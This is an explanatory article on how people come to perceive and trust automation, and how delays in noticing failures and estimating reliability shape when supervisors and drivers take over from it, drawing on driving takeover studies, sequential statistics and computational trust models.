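# Time delays in how people perceive automation and come to trust it

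## Supervisory control, trust and the problem of delay

Trust in automation is a person's attitude toward a machine that does part of their work. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, took up the subject because trust affects whether people use automation well. Some people rely on automation that is failing or refuse automation that would help them. Trust also changes with experience, usually after a delay. A pilot or plant operator has to notice that the automation's performance has got worse, form an opinion about it, and then decide whether to step in. These steps take time, and the performance may change again before the person has finished.

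### One operator, one fault

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modelled people running a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. The plant has a pump for the raw juice, a pump for steam and a heater. The operator can leave the plant to an automatic controller or run it by hand, and tries to produce as much juice as possible without burning any or having to recycle it. The simulation uses realistic heat equations that include time lags.

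Suppose the automatic controller starts to supply too little steam. The operator sees no change at first because the juice cools gradually. As the displayed temperature falls, the operator may be looking at another part of the screen. When they look back, the reading is low, but readings fluctuate in any working plant, so a single low one is weak evidence of a problem. After a few more low readings, the operator concludes that the controller is not keeping up, and their trust in it begins to fall gradually. Even then they may leave the controller on, since running the plant by hand has its own risks. In Gao and Lee's model, the operator switches to manual control only when trust in the automation has dropped below confidence in their own manual skill by a certain margin.

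Gao and Lee compared their model with an earlier experiment in which 24 people ran the plant in four-minute trials. Within a trial, people tended to use automatic control either the whole time or not at all, an odd pattern that fits this account. Someone who watched only the switch would therefore see no change for a while and then a jump, and would miss all the changes of mind before it.

In supervisory control, automation runs a process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* that the name comes from an analogy with a supervisor and human staff. The supervisor gives general orders, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. In the strict sense, the computer measures the process through its own sensors, acts on it, and measures again, with only occasional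 adjustment from the person. A looser sense also covers a computer that condenses data for a display, or turns a command into detailed actions without checking the result. The person may not know which of these the computer is doing, because everything they see and do passes through it.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from what happened. This cycle contains loops with very different delays. A supervisor who monitors and makes small adjustments sees the effect quickly. The loop from an intervention back to new instructions takes longer, and the loop from experience back to better plans takes longest. It therefore makes little sense to ask how long a human supervisor's delay is without specifying the loop.

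### Belief, trust, intention and reliance

Most of what the juice operator went through would be called "trust" in everyday speech. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that much of the later research builds on, divides it into belief, trust, intention and reliance, a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Belief is the operator's estimate of how capable or reliable the automation is. Beliefs feed trust, which Lee and See define as an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to failure. Trust shapes an intention, such as to leave the controller on. The sequence ends in reliance, the behaviour of actually leaving the task to the automation.

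The distinctions matter because reliance by itself is weak evidence about trust. An operator may trust the controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. An operator may also keep relying on a controller they hardly trust because they have even less confidence in their own manual skill.

*Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019) defines trust as a person's propensity to accept vulnerability and unpredictability and use the automation anyway, as measured by stated intentions or by actions. This definition is reasonable for many purposes, but it causes problems when researchers measure delays. If using the automation is the measure of trust, no interval between trust and reliance can appear in the data. Lee and See's scheme allows for that interval, so it is better for questions about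 timing.

Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is how well the automation performs. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the operator acts on the automation's perceived trustworthiness and has no direct access to its actual trustworthiness. An operator who wrongly doubts a sound system may spend a lot of time checking its low-level functions.

Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between trust and the automation's actual capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They also define temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. When it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes.

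Trust can look well calibrated on average and still have poor temporal specificity. Suppose a controller works properly for an hour except between minutes 20 and 30, and an operator's trust follows its performance exactly, but ten minutes late. The operator trusts the controller throughout the fault, then distrusts it from minute 30 to minute 40, when it is working again. Average trust over the hour equals average performance, but trust is too high for ten minutes and then too low for ten. An operator who acts on that trust will take over just as the fault ends. Lee and See write, "Poor temporal specificity will act as a time delay." They predict from their conceptual model that this will produce an unstable pattern of reliance, but they did not measure it.

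### Feedback and delay

The idea that a delay can make behaviour unstable comes from control engineering, and a shower illustrates it. A bather who holds a hand under the water and adjusts the tap according to what they feel is using feedback, because the result of each action shapes the next. Engineers call this closed-loop control, which means acting on the measured difference between the desired result and the actual one. A bather who sets the tap to the position that worked yesterday and steps in without testing the water is using open-loop control, which means acting on a plan or prediction without waiting for the measured result. The prediction comes from an internal model, here the bather's knowledge of how this particular shower behaves, and open-loop control is only as good as that model. Closed-loop control also works in an unfamiliar shower, where yesterday's tap position is no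 help, provided that the bather feels the change in temperature soon enough.

The mathematics magazine Plus describes a bather who turns up the heat and feels no change, because the hot water is still on its way through the pipes. The bather turns it up further, and the water arrives far too hot. They turn it down, again feel nothing for a while, turn it down too far, and end up cold. Each correction is sensible given what the bather can feel at the time, but the delay makes the temperature swing between too hot and too cold.

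A response can be late because of dead time, lag or both. Dead time is the interval after a change before any response begins, such as the seconds before hot water reaches the shower head. A lag is a gradual response that starts at once but takes time to complete, such as the slow warming of the water as the pipes heat up. Engineers describe a simple lag by its time constant, the time it takes to complete about 63% (1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718) of its response to a sudden change. They don't use the time to 100% because, as the chemical engineer Skogestad explains, a response of this kind generally takes infinitely long to finish. When dead time and lag occur together, the time constant is measured from the end of the dead time.

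With numbers, suppose the water starts at 15 °C and will settle at 40 °C, with a dead time of 5 seconds and a time constant of 20 seconds. After the dead time, the temperature t seconds after the turn of the tap is

15 + 25 × (1 − e^(−(t − 5)/20)).

For the first 5 seconds, the bather feels only 15 °C water. At 25 seconds, the water has completed 63% of its temperature rise and is at about 31 °C. It is near 37 °C at 45 seconds and near 39 °C at 65 seconds.

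Dead time is harder than lag for anyone relying on feedback. When someone turns up the heat in a shower that responds with a lag, the water is already getting warmer, which gives them a hint of where the temperature is heading. During dead time the temperature does not change, so they cannot tell whether the shower is slow or broken.

The juice operator's response to a fault contains both dead time and lag. While they are looking elsewhere, their belief does not change, which is dead time. Once they notice the problem, their trust falls gradually, a lag that depends partly on how much they trusted the controller before (researchers call this trust inertia). Lee and See describe a real case in which the dead time lasted until an accident. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening before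 it ran aground.

Trust and use form a feedback loop, because trust influences whether the operator uses the automation, and using it is often the only way to see how well it works. Once the juice operator has taken over by hand, the automatic controller no longer acts on the plant, so the operator cannot see whether a repaired controller works. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust does not fully recover after the automation improves.

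### The argument about delay

Li (2019), in *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms*, a master's thesis at the University of Pittsburgh, connected these ideas into an argument about human supervisors. Broken into steps, it has four premises:

1. People take much longer than automatic controllers to perceive what a display shows and to form a belief from it.
2. Delay limits what feedback can achieve.
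3. Decisions therefore shift toward anticipation. The operator commits to an action on the strength of a prediction, and the result comes in later.
4. Anticipated decisions are harder to verify. Verification means comparing what the automation was expected to do with what it did, and the longer the wait, the less likely the two are to match.

Li's argument for a shift toward anticipation depends on a limit on feedback that Li does not state. The thesis takes its framework from Sheridan's (2019) *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation*, which adapted, among other things, a type of controller with an internal model to describe trust. Li quotes Sheridan on how far an operator commits to open-loop action but gives no citation for the passage about slow human perception, so it seems fairest to credit that step to Li, working from Sheridan's model. In *A Kalman estimation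 model of human trust in supervisory control*, Li, Lewis and Sycara (2020) presented the model as the first computational one to combine open-loop anticipation of trust with closed-loop feedback.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Whether a delay limits feedback depends on how quickly the automation's performance changes. An operator who needs a minute to spot a change is too slow for a pump that fails in seconds but fast enough for a filter that clogs over a month. An operator who faces a long delay might wait for the result instead of trying to predict it, and a result that arrives late can still be clear.

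The comparison between people and controllers covers the time a person takes to sense and judge and the time a controller takes to sense and compute. It excludes the delay in the process itself, and many processes are slow. The chemical engineers' association AIChE gives the example of a 100-metre pipe carrying material at 2 metres per second, which has a dead time of 50 seconds. If the sensor is at the far end, a person and an automatic controller both wait out those 50 seconds and differ only in what happens after the sensor registers the change. If the controller then needs 0.1 seconds and the person needs 20, the person is 200 times slower at the part the premise is about, but the total delays are 50.1 and 70 seconds, a difference of about 40%. In a slow plant, then, the premise could be entirely true and not matter very much.

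Li's own examples do not clearly separate delays in human perception from delays elsewhere. In one, a factory operator changes a machine's settings and sees no result for minutes or hours because the machine responds slowly. In another, a supervisor on Earth waits several seconds for news of a robot in space. Both people have good reason to plan ahead, though an automatic controller in their place would wait just as long. The examples support the idea that delay from any source pushes decisions toward anticipation, but they are not evidence of how slowly people perceive.

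Li's one figure, a delay of around 10 seconds, has a similar problem, because it does not show how much of that time went into perceiving the display. Twenty people supervised a swarm of 32 simulated robots searching for hidden targets and reported their trust by moving a slider. Li fitted a model to each person's record, trying delays from 0 to 30 seconds. The fitted delays were much longer than the 0.15 to 0.25 seconds that Li cites as the published delay for nerves and muscles in manual control tasks. Li attributes the 10 seconds partly to the swarm, whose behaviour takes time to settle after a command, and suggests that a change in trust may have to build up before a person bothers to move the slider. The estimate therefore combines the robots' response, the operator's perception, the change in trust and the decision to report it, so it is not strong evidence that people are slow to perceive.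 The slider record is also coarse. Participants were required to report their trust only every 30 seconds, though they were encouraged to update it in between, and the estimated delay is shorter than that interval. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* identifies a related limitation as one of the major ones in current models, which do not adequately explain how trust measurements relate to the parts of the model.

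## How long it takes to notice and understand a displayed change

Li's first premise is that people take much longer than automatic controllers to perceive what a display shows and to form a belief from it. Perception is easier to measure than belief formation. When a reading changes, the operator has to look at the display, notice the change, identify it, choose a response and move. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe much the same sequence for drivers who take over from an automated car, except that the drivers must also return their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.

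### Reaction time

In the simplest laboratory test, a person waits for one expected signal, such as a light, and presses a button when it comes on. This simple reaction time, which covers detection and a very small movement, is about 0.2 seconds, in line with the delay Li cites for manual control tasks. It rises to nearly 0.4 seconds if the person has to identify the signal first and press only for the right one.

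Choosing between responses takes longer still. In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, a result now known as the Hick–Hyman law:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of equally likely signals, each with its own response, a is the reaction time when there is only one, and b is the time that each doubling of n adds. If a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, an operator with two warning lights and a button for each needs 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.35 seconds. With eight lights and eight buttons, the operator needs 0.2 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.65 seconds. Hyman also found that people respond more slowly to rare signals. Faults in good automation are rare, so supervisors will probably respond to them more slowly.

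The law describes people who know every possible signal and have learned how to respond to each. The juice plant operator who sees a low temperature, however, has to work out whether the cause is the steam pump, the heater, a bad sensor or ordinary fluctuation, and this can take far longer than any button press.

Movement is usually quick. A driver needs roughly 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake. It takes longer if the driver's hands are full. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers holding a phone or tablet took back control 1.33 seconds later on average.

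An automatic controller reads its sensor at a fixed sampling interval, compares the reading with the target value, and sends a command. In process plants the interval is commonly between 0.1 and 1 second. It is shorter in cars. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings from cars with driver assistance in which the signals update up to 100 times a second, or every 0.01 seconds. A person who is already watching eight lights and has to move a foot needs a little under a second in total to respond. That is nearly 100 times the car's interval, but no longer than a slow plant controller's.

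### Waiting for the next look

Supervisors are often not watching a given display because they have other displays to check and other work to do. If a supervisor checks a display at a fixed interval T, and a change is equally likely to occur at any moment between checks, the supervisor sees it after T/2 on average and after T at most. The average delay is therefore 5 seconds with checks every 10 seconds, and 2.5 minutes with checks every 5 minutes.

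A controller that samples every 0.1 seconds detects a change after 0.05 seconds on average, half the sampling interval. An operator who looks at the display every five minutes takes 150 seconds on average, 3,000 times as long. This delay is the dead time in the operator's response, and differences of a few tenths of a second in reaction time hardly matter next to it.

The calculation also tends to underestimate the wait, because it assumes evenly spaced looks. If the gaps instead alternate between one minute and nine minutes, the operator still looks 12 times an hour, but a random change has a 90% chance of falling in a long gap, and the average wait rises from 2.5 to 4.1 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the operator notices the change at the first look. If the operator has only a 50% chance of noticing it at each look, the average wait with regular five-minute checks is 7.5 minutes.

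An alarm removes most of this wait if people can notice it without looking. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) tested this on a closed track in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Twenty-five people did tasks such as writing emails at the wheel of a car that steered itself and controlled its own speed. They took an average of 4.8 seconds to regain control when the only signal to take over was a light, and 1.3 seconds when the seat also vibrated. Most of the difference was probably the time before they looked up, and they sometimes missed a yellow light altogether.

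### Drivers who are told to take over

Takeover time runs from the request to take control, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The largest available meta-analysis, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

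Much of that range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. Drivers who only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Within the same experiment, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time before a collision or before the automation reached its limit. They were one second faster the second time they had to take over. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. Takeover time depends on both, so it can be much longer than the time a driver needs to perceive the request.

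Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites records of 1,143 real takeovers from four manufacturers. The takeovers took 1.14 seconds on average, with the manufacturers' individual averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The people in those cars were probably trained test drivers with their eyes on the road, which would explain some of the difference from the simulators. Liang and colleagues also stress that takeover times are skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than average. A design that allows only for the average driver will give these people too little time.

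It is less clear how much a complicated scene slows people down. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, as one would expect if they had more to take in before choosing what to do. But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which pooled 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter times and suggests drivers pay closer attention when traffic is heavy. Both effects could be real and partly cancel each other out.

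Taking a second or two to notice and understand a displayed change can still be too slow. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests from 2025 in which two cars issued takeover requests when they were about to leave their lane. The requests came 0.56 seconds before the departure in one car and 0.47 seconds before it in the other. A driver who waited for the request would have almost no chance of responding in time, however quickly they understood it.

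The best-known contrast in this literature, between takeover times of 2.3 and 17 seconds, comes from a later experiment in the report by Blanco and colleagues. Another 25 people spent 90 minutes in a car that imitated a more capable system, one that would let them stop watching the road. They were free to use a tablet. Once in each half-hour session, the car asked them to take over. An imminent alert told them to turn off the automation now, and the car began to brake. They took 2.3 seconds on average when there was no visible danger and 2.1 when there was a box in the road. A staged alert began with a tone, a message to prepare for manual control and a countdown, then became more urgent if the driver did nothing. With this alert, drivers took 17.0 seconds on average to regain control.

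Across the experiments in the report, people reacted to takeover alerts, for example by looking up, within about 1.2 seconds on average. In the staged test, participants most likely spent the rest of the 17 seconds finishing what they were doing, because they saw how much time they had. The first stage lasted 20 seconds and did not yet ask anyone to take over. The participants had also watched a video of all four stages beforehand, so they knew that more warnings would follow. All of them took over before the third stage.

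Schwarz, Brown and colleagues quote both figures in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, a paper for an NHTSA conference, and add measurements from a simulator in which 20 drivers played a quiz on a tablet. The drivers took 4.13 seconds on average to respond to a cautionary request. Before a motorway exit, they got a request that escalated in three 10-second steps. One group responded after about 7.6 seconds and the largest group after about 22.4, just after the third and most urgent step began. One person took 31.6 seconds. These clusters suggest that some drivers were waiting for a more urgent warning, since perception alone would be unlikely to produce them.

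A driver who takes over quickly may not yet understand the situation. Schwarz and colleagues found that drivers often needed more than 20 seconds after taking over before their gaze returned to a normal pattern, and that rapid steering corrections varied more in the first 30 seconds than in the next 30. They conclude that drivers may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after they take control. The gaze figure is probably too high, though. The researchers measured the share of time spent looking at the road over a running 17-second window and counted 70% as normal. If each window covers the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who had been staring at a tablet, looked up at the moment of takeover and never looked away would still need about 12 seconds to reach 70%. The steering result does not have this problem, and it suggests that drivers act before they fully understand the situation.

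### Failures that nobody announces

On real roads, there is often no takeover request from which to measure takeover time. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They reviewed 6,206 of these by hand, leaving out planned manoeuvres such as turns, and found that in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the assistance switched off. This does not necessarily show foresight, because pressing the brake is a common way to switch the assistance off, and the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. The data give no takeover time because the recordings show when the driver acted, but not when the driver could first have known that something was wrong.

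Experimenters can get around this by causing the failure themselves. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had a simulated car drift toward the edge of a bend without warning. They note that in earlier laboratory studies, people responded to such silent failures within about one or two seconds when the need to steer was obvious. In their own experiment, people took longer when the drift was milder. They took over before the trial ended in 85.6% of trials. In the other 14.4%, they may still have noticed the drift, since each trial lasted only 15 seconds and a mild drift might not yet have called for action. The task was easy in one respect, because every trial contained a steering error, even if some were negligible, and drivers never had to stay alert through hours of faultless driving.

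Distracted people in a real car did much worse. In another experiment by Blanco and colleagues, 56 people spent three one-hour sessions in a partly automated car on a test track, again with tasks to do. The experimenter made the car drift out of its lane. When the car gave an alert as the drift began, only 1 of 54 people had to be told to take control, and the average time was 2.4 seconds. Without an alert, 23 of 49 had to be told. Those who noticed for themselves took 4.4 seconds on average, but this greatly understates the delay for the whole group because it excludes the 23 who did not notice.

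The same omission may explain why alerts seem to matter less in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, where they shortened the average takeover time by only 0.58 seconds. That average can include only people who took over, and many experiments without an alert had something hard to miss on the road ahead. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* found a larger effect, with alerts associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times, but averaging completed takeovers still leaves out drivers who never noticed the failure.

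A driver can see through the windscreen that the car is drifting, but many supervisors of automation have only the display. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. The automation could fail by raising a false alarm or by failing to report something it should have (a miss). Participants failed to detect the misses about 2.5 times as often as the false alarms. A false alarm gives the operator something to check, while after a miss the display looks much as it does when all is well.

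Eye tracking showed that the participants divided their attention about equally between the three displays, regardless of reliability. Looking at a display regularly did not guarantee that they would notice its failures. They also did worse when they had more work to do. The experiment supports the claim that people overlook silent failures, but its published summary gives no detection times.

Even the best of those displays failed one time in twenty, which would be poor for an autopilot. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues point out in *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023) that researchers have rarely studied people monitoring nearly perfect systems, although people will rely on such systems when the stakes are high. Much of the evidence on very rare failures comes from accidents. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a landing gear light and did not notice that the autopilot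 was no longer holding their altitude, and the aircraft descended gradually into the Everglades. This crash and the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* show that trained crews can miss a failure for minutes or hours. How often this happens can't be estimated from accident reports, because they rarely include crews that noticed in time.

### People and controllers compared

A controller usually detects a change much sooner than a driver does if it measures that change directly. Even an alert driver who takes over in one second takes a hundred times as long as the 0.01 seconds between signals in a car. But Wang and Zhou cite studies in which automated vehicles responded to traffic with longer lags than human drivers. They also reviewed 323 cases in which a car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, a vehicle that was plainly visible on the video was missing from the recorded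 signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings do not show what the factory system had detected internally, so the cause of these discrepancies is unclear. Still, reading a sensor a hundred times a second does not help if the sensor has not picked up the car in front, and a driver looking through the windscreen may see it first.

Perception alone therefore supports the first premise for many supervisors, though mainly because they are looking elsewhere or have nothing to alert them. Once people notice a clear signal and know what it means, they are about a second slower than a fast controller. That delay is serious on a motorway but trivial in a plant that takes an hour to warm up. These experiments provide little evidence about the other half of the premise, which concerns belief. A driver who reads "turn off autodrive now" can obey without any opinion about how reliable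 the car is. The juice plant operator who sees one low temperature has no such instruction and has to decide whether the reading is evidence against the controller.

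## How much evidence a belief about reliability needs

One low temperature is weak evidence about the juice plant's controller because reliability is a rate. A controller that gets 95% of its tasks right and one that gets only 80% right could each succeed or fail on the next task. The operator needs to see a number of results to tell which kind they have. This takes time even for someone who notices every result at once and reasons perfectly, and a computer judging the controller from the same results would have to wait too.

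### Deciding with as few results as possible

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how short this wait can be. His *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a test in which the observer weighs the evidence after every result and stops as soon as it is strong enough. Suppose the operator knows that the controller's reliability is either 95% or 80%. After each task, they divide the probability of the result at 80% reliability by its probability at 95%, and add the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total.

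A failure is four times as likely at 80% reliability as at 95% (a 20% chance against 5%), so it adds ln 4, or 1.386, to the total. A success is slightly less likely at 80%, so it adds ln(0.80/0.95), or −0.172. If the operator accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, they stop and conclude that reliability is 80% when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, or that it is 95% when the total reaches −2.944. Three failures in the first ten tasks are just enough to conclude 80%, and 18 successes in a row are enough to conclude 95%.

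Suppose the true reliability is 80%. The total then rises on average by

0.2 × 1.386 − 0.8 × 0.172 = 0.140 per task.

The test ends at the correct threshold 95% of the time and at the wrong one 5% of the time, so the average total at the end is

0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944 = 2.65.

Dividing 2.65 by 0.140 gives about 19 tasks. To tell 98% reliability from 99%, the operator does the same calculation with smaller steps. A failure now adds ln 2, or 0.693, and a success subtracts 0.01015. If the true reliability is 98%, the total rises by an average of only 0.0039 per task, so the test takes about 680 tasks.

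| True reliability | Alternative to rule out | Average number of tasks | At one task a minute | At one task a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 19 | 19 minutes | 19 days |
| 95% | 80% | 28 | 28 minutes | 4 weeks |
| 98% | 99% | 680 | 11 hours 20 minutes | 1 year 10 months |
| 99% | 98% | 850 | 14 hours 10 minutes | 2 years 4 months |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The figures in the table slightly understate the average this test needs, because a failure usually carries the total some way past the threshold. They are the minimum for any test with these error rates, a result known as Wald's bound. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates this bound.

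Most of the difference between 19 and 680 comes from the rarity of failures. The operator sees about four failures before deciding in the first case and about 14 in the second, where each failure takes ten times as long to appear. Safety-critical systems are likely to be highly reliable, as *Understanding Is Key* points out, so their operators face a task at least as hard as telling 98% from 99%.

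### Keeping count

People presumably do not add up logarithms, but they may do something like counting. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with two running counts, α for successes and β for failures. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, each failure adds a different weight to β, and the predicted trust is

α / (α + β).

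The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before the first task. α and β define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. The ratio is the average of this distribution. The model predicts trust, whereas Gao and Lee's model has a separate equation for belief. But if both weights are 1, the same formula is a standard way to estimate a success rate, so it can also describe belief.

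Suppose someone starts with α = 10 and β = 5, and adds 2 to α for each success and 5 to β for each failure. Their trust begins at 10/15, or 67%. Two successes raise it to 14/19, or 74%. A failure then lowers it to 14/24, or 58%, and two more successes bring it back only to 18/28, or 64%.

The same failure matters much less later on. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the counts are 190 and 55, and trust is 78%. One more failure lowers it to 190/250, or 76%. A failure always adds 5 to β, but the total before the failure is 19 early on and 245 later. Trust is therefore stable, which is useful if the automation stays the same but a handicap if it changes.

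Trust in this example also never reaches the automation's true reliability, no matter how much experience the person has. If the automation is right 90% of the time, the ratio settles at (0.9 × 2) / (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5), or 78%, because failures carry more weight than successes.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones also gave threat alerts, which were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and the participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model used the ratings of the other 38 people, the person's own first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an earlier time-series model by Lee and Moray and 0.139 for Optimo, a probabilistic model by Xu and Dudek.

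The comparison is a little unfair to Optimo, which normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as when they intervene. Guo and Yang removed that input so that all three models used the same information about the drones' performance. The regular ratings also helped their own model, whose error rose to 0.085 when it received a new rating only every 25 trials. Their model fitted some participants badly, including those whose trust swung widely and four who reported almost no trust throughout.

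The model assumes that the automation's capability stays constant and that every result is a clear success or failure, known as soon as the task ends. Late results would delay every update. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) relaxes the requirement to wait for the end of a task. There, a robot that approaches an obstacle too quickly loses trust before anyone knows whether it will finish the task. The fitted weights were 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, so failures still counted more, but only by about 20%.

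### Remembering cases

A person might instead judge the automation by the cases they can remember, without keeping a count. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) simulates this with instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar past experiences. The model stores each experience as a situation, the choice made and the outcome.

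Memories in the model fade with time and grow stronger with repetition. A single experience from t time units ago has a strength of 1/√t, so after 100 units it has a tenth of the strength it had after one. The strengths of repeated experiences are added together. The model takes the logarithm of the total and adds random noise. It then estimates reliability by averaging the remembered outcomes, giving more weight to memories that are stronger or more similar to the present situation. A recent failure can therefore lower the estimate sharply even after a long run of successes, which can't happen in Guo and Yang's model.

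Lebiere and colleagues applied the model to a task in which people searched aerial images for a red circle. On each trial, a person could take a hint from an automated assistant, which answered at once and was right 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The screen also showed how old the assistant's data were, how many sensors they came from, or both. Across four versions of this display, people's average estimates of the assistant's reliability ranged from 74% to 82%, and the model's ranged from 77% to 81%.

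All of these estimates were above the true 70%, which the model's choices may explain. The model chose the assistant mainly when the displayed information suggested that the hint would be good, and on those trials the assistant was right 77% to 82% of the time. The model's estimate was about right for the results it had received, but those results were a biased sample. A supervisor who uses automation only on easy jobs could make the same mistake, and more results of the same kind would not correct it.

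The researchers developed the model using these same people's data, so its match with their ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. The match is also little evidence of how quickly people learn, because the researchers compared only ratings given after many trials.

In further simulations, Lebiere and colleagues added extra failures to the automated assistant. In displays with one kind of information, the model turned to the commander 49% of the time when the failures were concentrated in the first third of the trials, compared with 40% when the same number were spread throughout. Failures concentrated in the middle third had about the same effect as spread-out ones. This suggests that early failures reduce reliance for longer, though the study did not test this prediction with people. The effect on belief is unclear because the text describes a fall in the model's reliability estimates,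 but the published figures show estimates of 81% to 83%, no lower than without the extra failures.

### Uncertain causes and changing reliability

Wald's test assumes that the observer can tell whether the automation failed. The juice plant operator often can't, because a low temperature reading could also come from a bad sensor or an unusually cold batch of juice. Suppose such causes make 10% of all tasks look like failures regardless of what the controller does. A 95% reliable controller then appears to fail on 14.5% of tasks, and an 80% reliable one on 28%. These rates are harder to tell apart, so the average wait rises from 19 tasks to about 44. The estimate of 44 assumes that the operator already knows the 10% figure and doesn't have to learn it as well.

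The consequences of a failure can also affect how people judge it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Yang, Schemanske and Searle asked 75 people to identify pictures they had seen before, with help from an automated aid. People lost more trust after a wrong recommendation if their own final answer was also wrong, even though the aid had made the same error either way. They gained more trust from a correct recommendation if they would have got the answer wrong without it. People who respond this way are learning partly how useful the automation has been to them, rather than how often it is right.

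Reliability may also change while the operator is estimating it. An operator who weighs all results equally will then adjust slowly. If the automation has worked at one level of reliability for 200 tasks, the operator's estimate will need another 200 tasks at a new level to move halfway there. Giving more weight to recent results speeds this up but makes the estimate fluctuate even when reliability is constant.

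*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) examined how people handle this trade-off by reanalysing three experiments. In these, 240 people classified ships with an automated aid, learned immediately whether the aid was right, and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. People's estimates moved toward the true reliability but lagged behind it, and on average they never fully caught up.

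The model that fitted best overall has two estimates of reliability, one slow and one fast. After each result, both move toward it by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, and the fast estimate's fraction is larger. The person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. In one condition, the average fitted fractions were 3% and 35%, and the switch came at a difference of 31 percentage points. If both estimates start at 95%, a single failure lowers the slow one to 92% and the fast one to 62%. The difference is just under 31 points, so the person reports 92%. A second failure in a row lowers the estimates to 89% and 40%, and the person reports 40%. If the next result is a success, the person returns to the slow estimate, which is now 90%.

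A model that weighs all results equally, much like Guo and Yang's with equal weights, was the clear best fit for no more than 9% of classifiable people in each condition, and for only 4% even when the aid's reliability never changed. Strickland and colleagues also tested models in which people recall a single past result, and these fitted some participants best. They did not test Lebiere and colleagues' proposal that people blend many memories.

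These experiments give some idea of how much of the delay comes from people. In two conditions, the aid switched between 95% and 55% reliability every 40 tasks. By the same arithmetic as before, Wald's test needs an average of about four tasks to identify the 55% level and six or seven to identify the 95% level, but people's estimates still lagged well after that. People had less information than the test uses, since they did not know the two levels or when a change might come. The slider also returned to 50% before every answer, which may have pulled some estimates toward the middle. Still, people had plenty of evidence, and much of the remaining delay seems likely to have come from them.

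An experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, supports the same conclusion. In it, 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each result, people changed their estimate of the assistant's accuracy by about half as much as they would have under Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for combining a starting belief with new evidence.

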